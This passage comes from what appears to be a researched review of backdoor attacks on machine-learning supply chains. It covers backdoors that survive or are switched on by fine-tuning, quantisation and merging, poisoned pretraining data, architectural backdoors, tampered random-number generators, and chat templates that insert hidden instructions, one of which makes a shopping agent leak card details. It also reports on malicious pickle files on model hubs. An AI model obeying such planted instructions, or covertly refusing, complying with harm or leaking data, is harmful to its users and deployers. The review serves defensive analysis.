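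The paper also reports that reinforcement learning sometimes increases attack success, for instance from 6% to 12%. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a rise of that size could easily be chance.

A more serious problem is that the backdoored versions of the largest model performed much worse than the original. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, while the backdoored versions solved 5% to 7% on release and did no better after the developer's training. A developer who compared them with the original would have rejected them. The 7-billion-parameter model has no such drop, but it solved only 9% of the tasks after all its training. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but not whether it can do so in an agent good enough to deploy. Kimi K2.5 is also much larger than any of the three models, and their results show no trend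 with size that could be used to predict what would happen in it.

Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors and weakens others. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice triggered the attack. With as little as two minutes of real recordings, the attack worked on 90.2% of that person's clips in one model and 97.0% in another, but clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors that made a model recite long stretches of malicious code.

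### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker can also use the client's fine-tuning to activate a backdoor. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave well when a client downloads them but misbehave after the client fine-tunes them on harmless data.

The attacker can't know what the client will do, so it rehearses. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on a general set of instructions and measures how far the copy is from the behaviour it wants. It then corrects the original weights, not the copy. An exact correction would require tracing how each original weight influenced all 50 steps. Gloaguen and colleagues skip this and apply the copy's correction directly to the original, a shortcut that works well enough in practice. Leaving out the constants that balance its parts, the attacker minimises

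$$D(\theta,\theta_0)+L_B(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))+L_B(\theta+\varepsilon),$$

where $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ is the model after the rehearsal. The term $D$ keeps the released model's answers close to those of a harmless model $\theta_0$. The last term asks for the misbehaviour after a random disturbance $\varepsilon$ of the weights, which makes the attack less dependent on the details of the rehearsal.

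The researchers tested three behaviours: inserting a brand name into answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. The table shows how often some of the models showed these behaviours before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on different data.

| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
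| Brand name, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Harmful requests, honest Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Needless refusals, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |

The comparison with the untampered model matters because ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training on its own. On the code data, this effect accounts for nearly half of the 89.9%.

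The attack fails when the client's fine-tuning data contradict the planted behaviour. General instruction data pair instructions with normal, helpful answers instead of the planted brand names or refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes this weakness and says it is unclear how far the attack generalises.

Gloaguen and colleagues' own tests only partly support their description of the attack as strongly robust to the client's choices. They repeated the brand-name attack on the 1-billion model with different settings. On medical questions, it succeeded 43.6% of the time with the usual settings and 31.1% after 10,000 steps. Doubling the learning rate reduced the success rate to 0.6%, and dividing it by five reduced the success rate to 4.8%. With a different optimiser, which decides how to adjust the weights, the success rate was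 0.4% or 2.5%. It was 8.8% with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. But the usual settings are close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training software, so many clients may well use them. The researchers used models with at most 3 billion weights because the rehearsals require so much computing.

These behaviours mostly need no trigger, so they are easier to find. A client who tests the model again after fine-tuning would see brand names in its answers. Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a version that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain keyword, and ordinary testing would probably miss it.

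### Dormant backdoors in image models

In *Poison-then-Hide*, published in November, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) did the same for vision encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers that a client can use to build a classifier. Earlier attacks of this type were designed for clients who would keep part of the network frozen or train on data much like the attacker's. When the researchers retrained every layer on a new kind of image, those attacks often stopped working.

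Their own attack has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on its own sample of the client's kind of images, then designs a faint pattern that does nothing in the original but causes the chosen error in all the copies.
2. It trains the encoder on the honest task and the backdoor together.
3. It trains the encoder to ignore the pattern, while keeping the weights close to where they were.

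Training on the honest task in the second stage was important. The researchers think this makes the backdoor rely on the same internal features as the honest task, so the client's training preserves it.

In one test, the client fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network to sort aerial photographs into 45 categories, and the attacker wanted triggered photographs labelled "parking lot". The trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, however, the released network sorted only 2% of these photographs correctly, about as many as random guessing would, so a client could not have learned much by testing it on this task.

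The usual success rate also exaggerates the effect when there are few categories, because it counts images that already belong to the attacker's category. In a test on tissue images with two categories, tumour and no tumour, an older attack scored 57% although its trigger changed almost no decisions. Jin and colleagues therefore also report how often the trigger changes a different answer to the attacker's category. For their own attack on the same images, the usual rate was 92% and the stricter rate was 72%.

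The attacker has to guess the client's task. The stricter success rate was 45% when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the client fine-tuned on such photographs. It fell to 0.04% when the client fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, even though the ten categories were the same. In a single run using LoRA on the house numbers, the standard success rate was 55%.

### Checkpoints that record the client's data

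A corrupted checkpoint can also compromise the client's privacy. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) changed pretrained models so that fine-tuning writes some of the client's examples into the weights, where the attacker can later read them.

The basic part is a single unit that computes $h=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$ from an input $x$. The attacker sets $w$ and $b$ so that very few inputs activate it. When an example $x$ does, gradient descent changes the unit's weights by

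$$\Delta w=-\eta g\,x,\qquad \Delta b=-\eta g,$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the unit affected the error. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives $x$ exactly. If $b$ fell by 0.2 and two of the weights fell by 0.06 and 0.16, the corresponding entries of the example were 0.3 and 0.8. The attacker knows the original weights, so it can work out the changes by subtraction.

Later examples would normally overwrite this record. Feng and Tramèr prevent that by connecting the unit so strongly to the model's output that activating it produces an essentially random answer. With $C$ categories, that answer is wrong with probability $1-1/C$, or 99% for 100 categories. When the answer is wrong, the correction pushes the unit so far down that it never activates again, so the example stays in the weights until training ends.

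In larger networks, the attacker also has to make several units respond to the same example, because otherwise each unit would store a fragment of a different example. Feng and Tramèr did this in BERT and in a vision transformer, and recovered recognisable greyscale photographs and nearly complete questions from the fine-tuning data.

The altered models were less accurate than the originals, though an attacker could make up for this by starting from a better model. Feng and Tramèr report only fine-tuning runs in which the model remained useful, reasoning that a client whose training failed would try again. They assumed that the client retrains all the weights, and they did not test LoRA.

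To read the stored examples directly, the attacker needs the client's fine-tuned weights, which it would have if the client published the model on a hub. An attacker who can only query the model has fewer options. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a training image from a small image network with fewer than 10,000 queries. They could also plant a unit that reveals with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data. Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), also tries to reveal whether a record was in the training data, using poisoned image and language models.

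Training with differential privacy adds noise to each update and guarantees a limit on what the model can reveal about any one record. That limit still holds under this attack, but many developers set it loosely because leaks in practice had seemed much smaller than the guarantee allows. With a corrupted checkpoint, the leak came close to the limit.

Attackers can also use backdoored models to steal data once the models are in use. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a published agent model that passes on personal details its users have stored with it.

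### Adapters, merging and quantisation

Many clients change a model without training it, by quantising it, deleting some of its weights (pruning), merging it with another model or adding someone else's adapter. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) warns that a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor when a client merges it with harmless ones.

Quantisation can activate an attack because it rounds many different weights to the same value. If the allowed values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. An attacker can plant misbehaviour in the rounded model and then adjust the full-precision weights until the model behaves well, while ensuring that each weight still rounds to the same value. When the client rounds the weights, the adjustment is lost and the misbehaviour returns.

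That trick depends on the details of one rounding method. In *All-in-One* (October 2026), Zhan, Egashira and colleagues target several kinds of change at once by treating each as a disturbance of the weights. During training, they imitate rounding with random noise, pruning with random deletions, and merging by shrinking the attacker's changes and adding noise. They train the undisturbed model to behave well and the disturbed versions to misbehave.

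One of their attacks plants a backdoor that makes the model answer in Chinese when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The table shows how often the phrase worked in two models after some of the 13 changes they tested.

| Change by the client | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (NF4) | 95% | 73% |
| Quantisation to about 4 bits (GGUF) | 78% | 38% |
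| Pruning a fifth of the weights (Wanda) | 46% | 50% |
| Removing about a tenth of the layers (LaCo) | 8% | 26% |
| Merging with an honest model (task arithmetic) | 94% | 93% |

Across four models and three kinds of misbehaviour, 137 of 156 combinations reached a success rate of at least 20%, which is a low threshold. Results varied considerably with the method. An attack that inserts a brand name succeeded only 3% of the time in a test with 8-bit quantisation, which changes the weights less. The backdoored Llama model also scored about 9% lower than the original on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment, ordinary fine-tuning also activated the brand-name attack.

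These attacks matter for the intermediaries on Hugging Face that convert other developers' models, because an honest intermediary could test a model, find nothing wrong, quantise it and publish a file in which the backdoor is active.

### Poisoned data and honest publishers

A checkpoint can contain a backdoor even if its publisher is honest, because developers train language models on text from the public web, which outsiders can add to or alter. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be a very large amount for a large model.

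In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

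| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 250 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion. A 0.1% share would be about 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-weight model to make it comply with harmful requests. A client who gets fine-tuning data from outside contractors therefore faces a similar risk.

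The publisher's concern for its reputation and lack of harmful intent do not protect the client here, and a checksum would only confirm that the file is the one the publisher released.

The experiments leave uncertain whether such a backdoor would reach the client. The researchers chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it during pretraining, before any instruction or safety training. A publisher would normally add both kinds of training before release. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

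### Triggers that nobody planted

Nearly all these experiments measure a backdoor's survival by how often a single trigger, chosen by the researchers, still works. A client does not know the trigger, so they cannot make the same measurement. Even for the researchers, a falling success rate may be misleading, because the mechanism behind the trigger could still be in the model.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines this possibility in small image classifiers. A backdoored network maps triggered images to a certain region of its internal representation. The researchers estimate the direction of that region by comparing averages:

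$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|},$$

where $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the network's average internal values for images with and without the trigger. They then search for other small changes to an image that move it along $d$ and produce the attacker's category. Even where a defence, such as fine-tuning the network to unlearn the trigger, had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, the new changes worked more than 90% of the time.

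Honestly trained networks have adversarial examples too, so the 90% alone does not prove that a backdoor remained. A standard method for finding adversarial examples, which ignores $d$, worked about as well. The researchers reply that this method's changes often move images along $d$ too, which suggests that the changes exploit the same mechanism. But in any network, a change that produces the attacker's category may well move an image towards that category's region. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with an honestly trained network, like the control that Eggen and colleagues ran.

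The search also uses the network's weights after the defence, which an attacker who published a checkpoint would not have if the client fine-tuned it privately.

Jin and colleagues found more direct evidence that a weakened backdoor can recover. They took the fine-tuned aerial-photograph classifier, in which the trigger worked 87% of the time, and pruned the units that clean images rarely activated. The trigger's success fell to 20%, but accuracy also fell, from about 93% to 62%. They then fine-tuned the classifier on more clean data, as a client would to repair the damage. This restored the accuracy and raised the trigger's success to 48%.

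## Experiments on tampered architectures, random number generators and chat templates

A client who distrusts a downloaded checkpoint can discard the weights and train the same network from scratch on its own data. This removes any backdoor stored in the weights, including one that no test could find. But the client normally keeps other material that it did not write, such as the code that defines the architecture, the libraries that supply random numbers and the files that came with the model. Researchers have planted backdoors in all of these. Most of these attacks do not change the weights, so inspecting the weights does not reveal them. The main objection is that a careful client would notice the tampering, because people can read code but cannot read millions of weights.

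### A trigger detector in the network's structure

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the architectural backdoor, a part of the network's structure that reacts to a trigger regardless of the weights. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the corner of an image.

In an ordinary image classifier, the image passes through layers that pick out visual features, then through a pooling layer that averages neighbouring values, and finally through layers that choose a category. The attacker adds a second route that carries the original image straight to the pooling layer, where a fixed formula looks for the checkerboard. If $p$ is a pixel's brightness, from $-1$ for black to $1$ for white, the formula gives each small patch of the image the score

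$$A=\operatorname{avg}\big[(e^{\beta p}-\delta)^{\alpha}\big]\cdot\operatorname{avg}\big[(e^{-\beta p}-\delta)^{\alpha}\big].$$

The first average is large if the patch contains white pixels and the second if it contains black ones, so the product is large only when both are present. The researchers used $\beta=\delta=1$ and $\alpha=10$ for a simpler detector. With those values, a checkerboard scores about 12,400, an all-white patch about 2 and a mid-grey patch 0. The network adds the score to its internal values. This changes almost nothing for most images, but the trigger's score is so large that it dominates the sum.

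The formula contains no weights, so training cannot change it. The detector needs its own route from the image because the attacker does not know what the client's final weights will be, and the checkerboard might no longer be recognisable after several layers of them.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with three backdoors. One came from poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, one from editing the weights by hand, and one was built into the architecture. All three worked more than 90% of the time. Acting as a suspicious client would, the researchers then reset every weight to a random value and trained the networks on photographs of twelve celebrities, repeating this 50 times.

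The trigger now had no more effect on the networks with the first two backdoors than on a network that had never had a backdoor. In networks with the architectural backdoor, it still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. One of these networks labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

The attack had two limitations. The attacker could cause errors but could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the added structure treated all categories alike. The network could also learn to cancel out the detector if ordinary images set it off too often during training.

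The attacker must control the architecture and its code, so a client who writes its own network definition and accepts only weights is safe from this attack. Reading the code could also reveal this version, because a direct route from the image to a late layer is unusual. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has such a route.

### Arbitrary triggers and chosen answers

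Later work removed most of the limitations. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built logic gates from arithmetic operations that have no weights. Combinations of such gates can compute any logical function, so a detector made from them can recognize any pattern.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output and let $d(x)$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In one design, the network returns

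$$f^*(x)=f(x)\,\big(1-d(x)\big).$$

The output equals $f(x)$ for ordinary inputs and zero for triggered ones, whatever the weights are. Training on triggered examples would not help either, because the gradient with respect to the weights is zero on those inputs. Other designs make the network give an answer the attacker chose.

Langford and colleagues tested twelve backdoor designs on CIFAR-10. All twelve worked on every triggered image, and none reduced accuracy on clean images. Half needed nine or fewer added lines of code. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%, and the other made it more than a hundred times slower. When they trained clean and backdoored versions from the same random numbers, the weights were identical to the last bit. An auditor who looks only at the weights therefore can't detect the backdoor, and this doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

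An architectural backdoor can also let one user attack another's requests. Servers usually process requests from several users together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations that copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. If the attacker's own request contains the trigger, the attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with a different one. The researchers built this into language models such as Google's Gemma-2b. The attacker can be another customer of the same service and doesn't have to get a trigger into the victim's input.

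### Vision-language models and the code that comes with them

In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the attack to models that combine images and text. At one layer, the altered code replaces the model's internal values $\phi(x)$ with

$$\tilde\phi(x)=\phi(x)+T(x)\,s,\qquad s=\lambda(\mu_{A}-\mu_{B}),$$

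where $T(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker calculates $s$ in advance from the model's average internal values on two sets of examples. Set $A$ shows the behaviour the attacker wants, set $B$ does not, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For one of the attacks, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

| Effect of the trigger | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless questions about images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.7% and 99.8% on two datasets |
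| Refuses harmless questions about images | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% |
| Calls harmful images harmless | Both of these | 100% |
| Adds violence to pictures made from harmless captions | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0% |
| Adds violence to pictures made from harmless captions | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 52.4% |
| Adds violence to pictures made from harmless captions | FLUX-1 | 91.4% |

Without the trigger, the models answered questions as accurately as before, and almost none of the generated pictures contained violence. An attack on image search did more damage. The trigger raised the share of searches with a woman in the top result from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share with the right image first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%.

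In the question-answering tests on refusals and harmful images, the trigger was the word "image". A client who asked a few ordinary questions about pictures would probably activate the backdoor, so these results do not show that it would escape notice. For the picture generators, Briglia and colleagues used a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "o". An honest tester would almost never type it, but the attacker needs a way to get it into the victim's prompt.

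The study also describes two ways altered model code reaches users. On Hugging Face, a publisher can store its own architecture code beside the weights, and the site's standard software runs that code if the user switches on an option to trust it. Legitimate models from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce also require this option, so requiring it is hardly a warning sign. An attacker can also publish a software package on GitHub, advertised as a way to run a popular model faster. If another project requires the package, a developer may install it without choosing to. A client who loads only the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture never runs the publisher's code.

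### Whether reviewers find the added code

Langford and colleagues asked eleven people from a university computer science department to look for architectural backdoors. The participants had two minutes to examine each file and identified the backdoors in 37% of cases. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes the participants as professional reviewers, but ten of the eleven were undergraduates or doctoral students.

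Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, most of them doctoral students. For each of two models, the participants received a clean and a backdoored version of the file that defines the architecture. They had 15 minutes to choose the versions they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and 18 of the 28 choices went to the backdoored version. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. Only one participant found a backdoor, in one of the two models.

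A quick reading is not a reliable check. The studies give less reason to doubt careful review, partly because the time limits were short. Participants in the second study also had both versions of each file, and a standard program that compares files line by line would have picked out the added code, which made up only 1% to 1.5% of the file. A client who can get the original developer's code can make the same comparison, though this does not help if the original developer is the attacker. Langford and colleagues also found that language models detected the backdoors better than people did, and the models available now are far more capable than those of early 2024.

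Reading the source code has a more basic limitation, because a program called a compiler usually translates the network into instructions for a particular kind of chip before anyone uses it. Childress and colleagues describe an attack called ImpNet, in which a doctored compiler adds the backdoor during this translation. The source code is clean, so a reviewer would have to examine the compiler or the translated model. The survey also warns about programs that design architectures by automated search. An extra route stands out less in the irregular networks they produce, and an attacker might tamper with the search itself.

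Software can sometimes prove that a particular kind of backdoor is absent. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces how information flows through a model's operations and checks that no user's input can affect the output of another user in the same batch. It found over 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked information between users, apparently by accident. These models choose how to round numbers while they are running, and one user's data can influence the rounding of another's. Because the program checks only for leaks within a batch, it would miss a backdoor that changes the answer to the request containing the trigger. It would also miss a backdoor that a doctored compiler added after the check.

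Another approach is to monitor the network while it runs. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on how a model's internal values normally change from layer to layer. For Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of ordinary ones. For the image-search model, it flagged 92.4% of triggered prompts and 9.9% of ordinary ones. The detector can usually also identify the word that caused the alarm. But it can catch the attack only when someone uses the trigger, and the researchers expect that an attacker could evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

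### The order of the training data

An attacker can also interfere with the random numbers that set the order of a network's training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, planted backdoors this way using only genuine examples with correct labels.

Suppose the attacker would like to use a poisoned batch $\hat X$ but cannot alter the data. It can search the genuine data for a batch $X$ with nearly the same gradient:

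$$\nabla_\theta L(X,\theta)\approx\nabla_\theta L(\hat X,\theta).$$

The search can be simple. Shumailov and colleagues drew genuine examples at random and kept the combinations that came closest. Even when individual matches were poor, the network learned the backdoor over several batches.

| Attack on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 | Triggered images given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
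| Poisoned data | 99% |
| Genuine data, attacker can see the network during training | 91% ± 13 |
| Genuine data, attacker trains a substitute network alongside | 68% ± 19 |

The wide ranges suggest that an attacker could not rely on any single run. Using the order of the examples to ruin a model was easier. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, regrouping the examples into different batches reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%.

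The backdoor ends up in the weights, so retraining with an untampered order would remove it. A client could inspect every training example and every line of the architecture and find nothing wrong, because the tampering could be in the software that samples the data, in the storage system or even in the operating system. A firm that trains in-house may never have read the code for any of these. Instead, it could record the order in which the examples arrived and check it against the order its chosen random seed should have produced.

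### A tampered generator in image models

The proofs about tampered random numbers concern numbers that become part of a model during training. Image generators also use random numbers every time they run. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. With a common method of removing the noise, the finished picture is

$$x_0=f_\theta(z,c),$$

where $z$ is the starting noise, $c$ is the user's prompt and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Anyone who controls the noise therefore has some control over the picture.

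*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise in three versions of Stable Diffusion with one that returned noise the attacker had chosen. It scored the similarity between pictures on a scale where 1 means identical. The victim's picture matched the planned one exactly, with a score of 1.00, if the attacker knew the prompt in advance. Without the prompt, the score was between 0.222 and 0.279, compared with 0.066 to 0.109 for unrelated noise.

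The perfect score is unsurprising, because the same noise, prompt and weights always give the same picture. The attacker has only selected one of the pictures the model could already produce for that prompt. The lower scores show that the attacker has limited influence when the prompt is unknown, which does not support the paper's description of the attack as independent of the prompt.

The paper also calls the attack inherently undetectable, which is true for a client who examines only the weights and prompts. But the attack requires changed code on the victim's machine, which could arrive in a malicious package, a tampered software image or a script from a model hub. Comparing the installed libraries with their official releases would reveal the change. In the simplest version, entering the same prompt twice would also reveal it, because the user would get the same picture both times.

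As a defence, You and colleagues generated random numbers with a quantum hardware device and passed them directly to the model as noise. This reduced the similarity on one version of Stable Diffusion from 1.00 to 0.183 because it bypassed the tampered function. An ordinary generator from a trusted source should therefore work too. An attacker who can change the client's code might also be able to intercept the numbers from the quantum device.

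### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is a small program that produces this sequence. It adds markers that show who wrote each message and usually puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, at the beginning. It runs every time someone sends a message. GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

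*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) showed that an attacker can turn a model's chat template into a backdoor without any training. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds one, it inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template. The attacker needs control of the files shipped with the weights, and could be any of the intermediaries who convert other developers' models.

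The trigger can be something users naturally write, such as a request to answer precisely, so the victim sets off the backdoor without the attacker's help. The model then follows the hidden instruction because developers trained it to prioritize system instructions.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each condition. The trigger reduced average accuracy from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest. Neither the altered template without the trigger nor the trigger with a clean template made much difference. A second backdoor made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker. This worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in a comment and 67% when encoded.

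The researchers also tested agents. On one benchmark, the trigger made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task 69% of the time, Mistral-8B 61% and Qwen3-8B 19%, compared with under 1% without it. Qwen3-8B often ran out of space for its reasoning or focused on the user's task, but it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally.

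Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, found much more variation. They used templates with an instruction for the model to put any text containing a certain word into a particular category.

| Model | Film reviews, 2 categories | News, 4 categories | Products, 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without a backdoor | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 79.4% | 30.7% |
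| Mistral-Small | 100.0% | 49.4% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The attack failed completely in two of these cases. Nobody outside the companies can change the templates of the last two models, which are closed, so Wang and colleagues put the instruction directly into the system prompt. Those results show how well the models obey hidden instructions, but not whether an attacker could deliver them. Both teams argue that better instruction-following makes the attack more reliable. If so, newer models may be more vulnerable, though Fogel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation.

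Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face to test its security scans, which raised no warning, and then removed the files. The site also did not detect an attack by Wang and colleagues. The scanners look for dangerous code, but a poisoned template contains only ordinary text and simple conditions. The site was not checking for this kind of tampering, so the result does not show that it would be hard to find. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper was published.

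A backdoor in a chat template should be one of the easiest attacks in this class to find by reading. It adds fewer than ten lines, although a full template can have hundreds. A client can extract the template and compare it with the original developer's version, or use that version instead. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this comparison, but warn that it would also flag many harmless changes because organisations often customise their templates. Automated checks for whether a template is malicious are less dependable. An attacker can disguise the trigger phrase to evade a scanner that looks for typical patterns. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to identify malicious templates, it caught only a small fraction.

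A hub could review templates much more efficiently than its users can. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates among them.

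## Scans and incident reports from public model hubs

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned templates to Hugging Face as harmless tests, but other people have uploaded models meant to harm whoever loaded them. Security companies and independent researchers reported several such campaigns in 2026. In each, the attacker relied on program code or a chat template rather than on anything a model had learned in training.

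### Why loading a model can run code

Many publishers save their models with pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and the instructions can call almost any function on the computer. They might call a function that creates an array of weights, but an attacker can include a call that passes commands to the operating system. These calls run while the file is loading, before the model has processed any input.

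A newer format called safetensors removes this danger by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of where each array begins and ends. The file contains nothing for the loader to execute, and the loader rejects any file with data left over. But backdoored weights are valid numbers, so safetensors doesn't protect against them. It also doesn't protect against code or templates in a model's other files.

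Pickle files remain common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories, each a folder of files that makes up one published model. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a client can't treat the format as a sign of malice. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, allow only approved operations by default when they open a pickle file. This blocks most attacks but can also block harmless models. One restricted loader that Qin and colleagues discuss failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models.

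Attackers can also use the custom model code that some publishers store beside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of this risk on model hubs, including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the custom code runs before the weights load. The main safeguard is that users must switch on a trust option before the code can run.

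In 2026, researchers found flaws that let a malicious repository run code even with that option off. Pluto Security disclosed one in June. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026), an attacker only needed to alter a model's configuration file, and the code ran when a user loaded the model normally.

Another company, Zafran Security, disclosed three flaws in July in the diffusers library, which people use to run image generators. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded its files in another. One attack changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. The publisher of a popular model could have made such a change briefly and then reversed it, affecting a few of the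 people downloading at that moment. Anyone who inspected the repository afterwards would have found it clean.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws on 1 May, nearly three months before Zafran published them, but users who had not updated were still exposed. Researchers found and reported these flaws, which is not evidence that anyone had exploited them.

### What the earlier scans counted

Security companies have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. JFrog flagged about 100 models in an early scan. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's computer remotely. JFrog noted that other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models. ReversingLabs later found two pickle-based models that also opened reverse shells, as Heise's *Hugging Face* describes.

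Much larger figures come from Protect AI, whose scanner flagged the models that Nguyen and colleagues traced through GitHub. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%). But Nguyen and colleagues describe the company's scan database as holding four million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. If The Next Web's four million figure counts scans rather than models, the share of affected models is closer to 3.7%.

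Neither percentage is an estimate of how many models are malicious, because most scanners flag operations that could be dangerous, whatever the publisher's reason for using them. Qin and colleagues tested scanners on a sample that included 21 pickle files Hugging Face's scan had labelled "unsafe", and the researchers classed all 21 as benign. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged a quarter of the 706 harmless files in the same test.

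The scans also miss real attacks. In March 2026, an independent report, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), described a supposed language model that was a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold one. The file opened a reverse shell when loaded. It had 108 downloads in three days, and every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet examined it.

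### Counterfeit models in 2026

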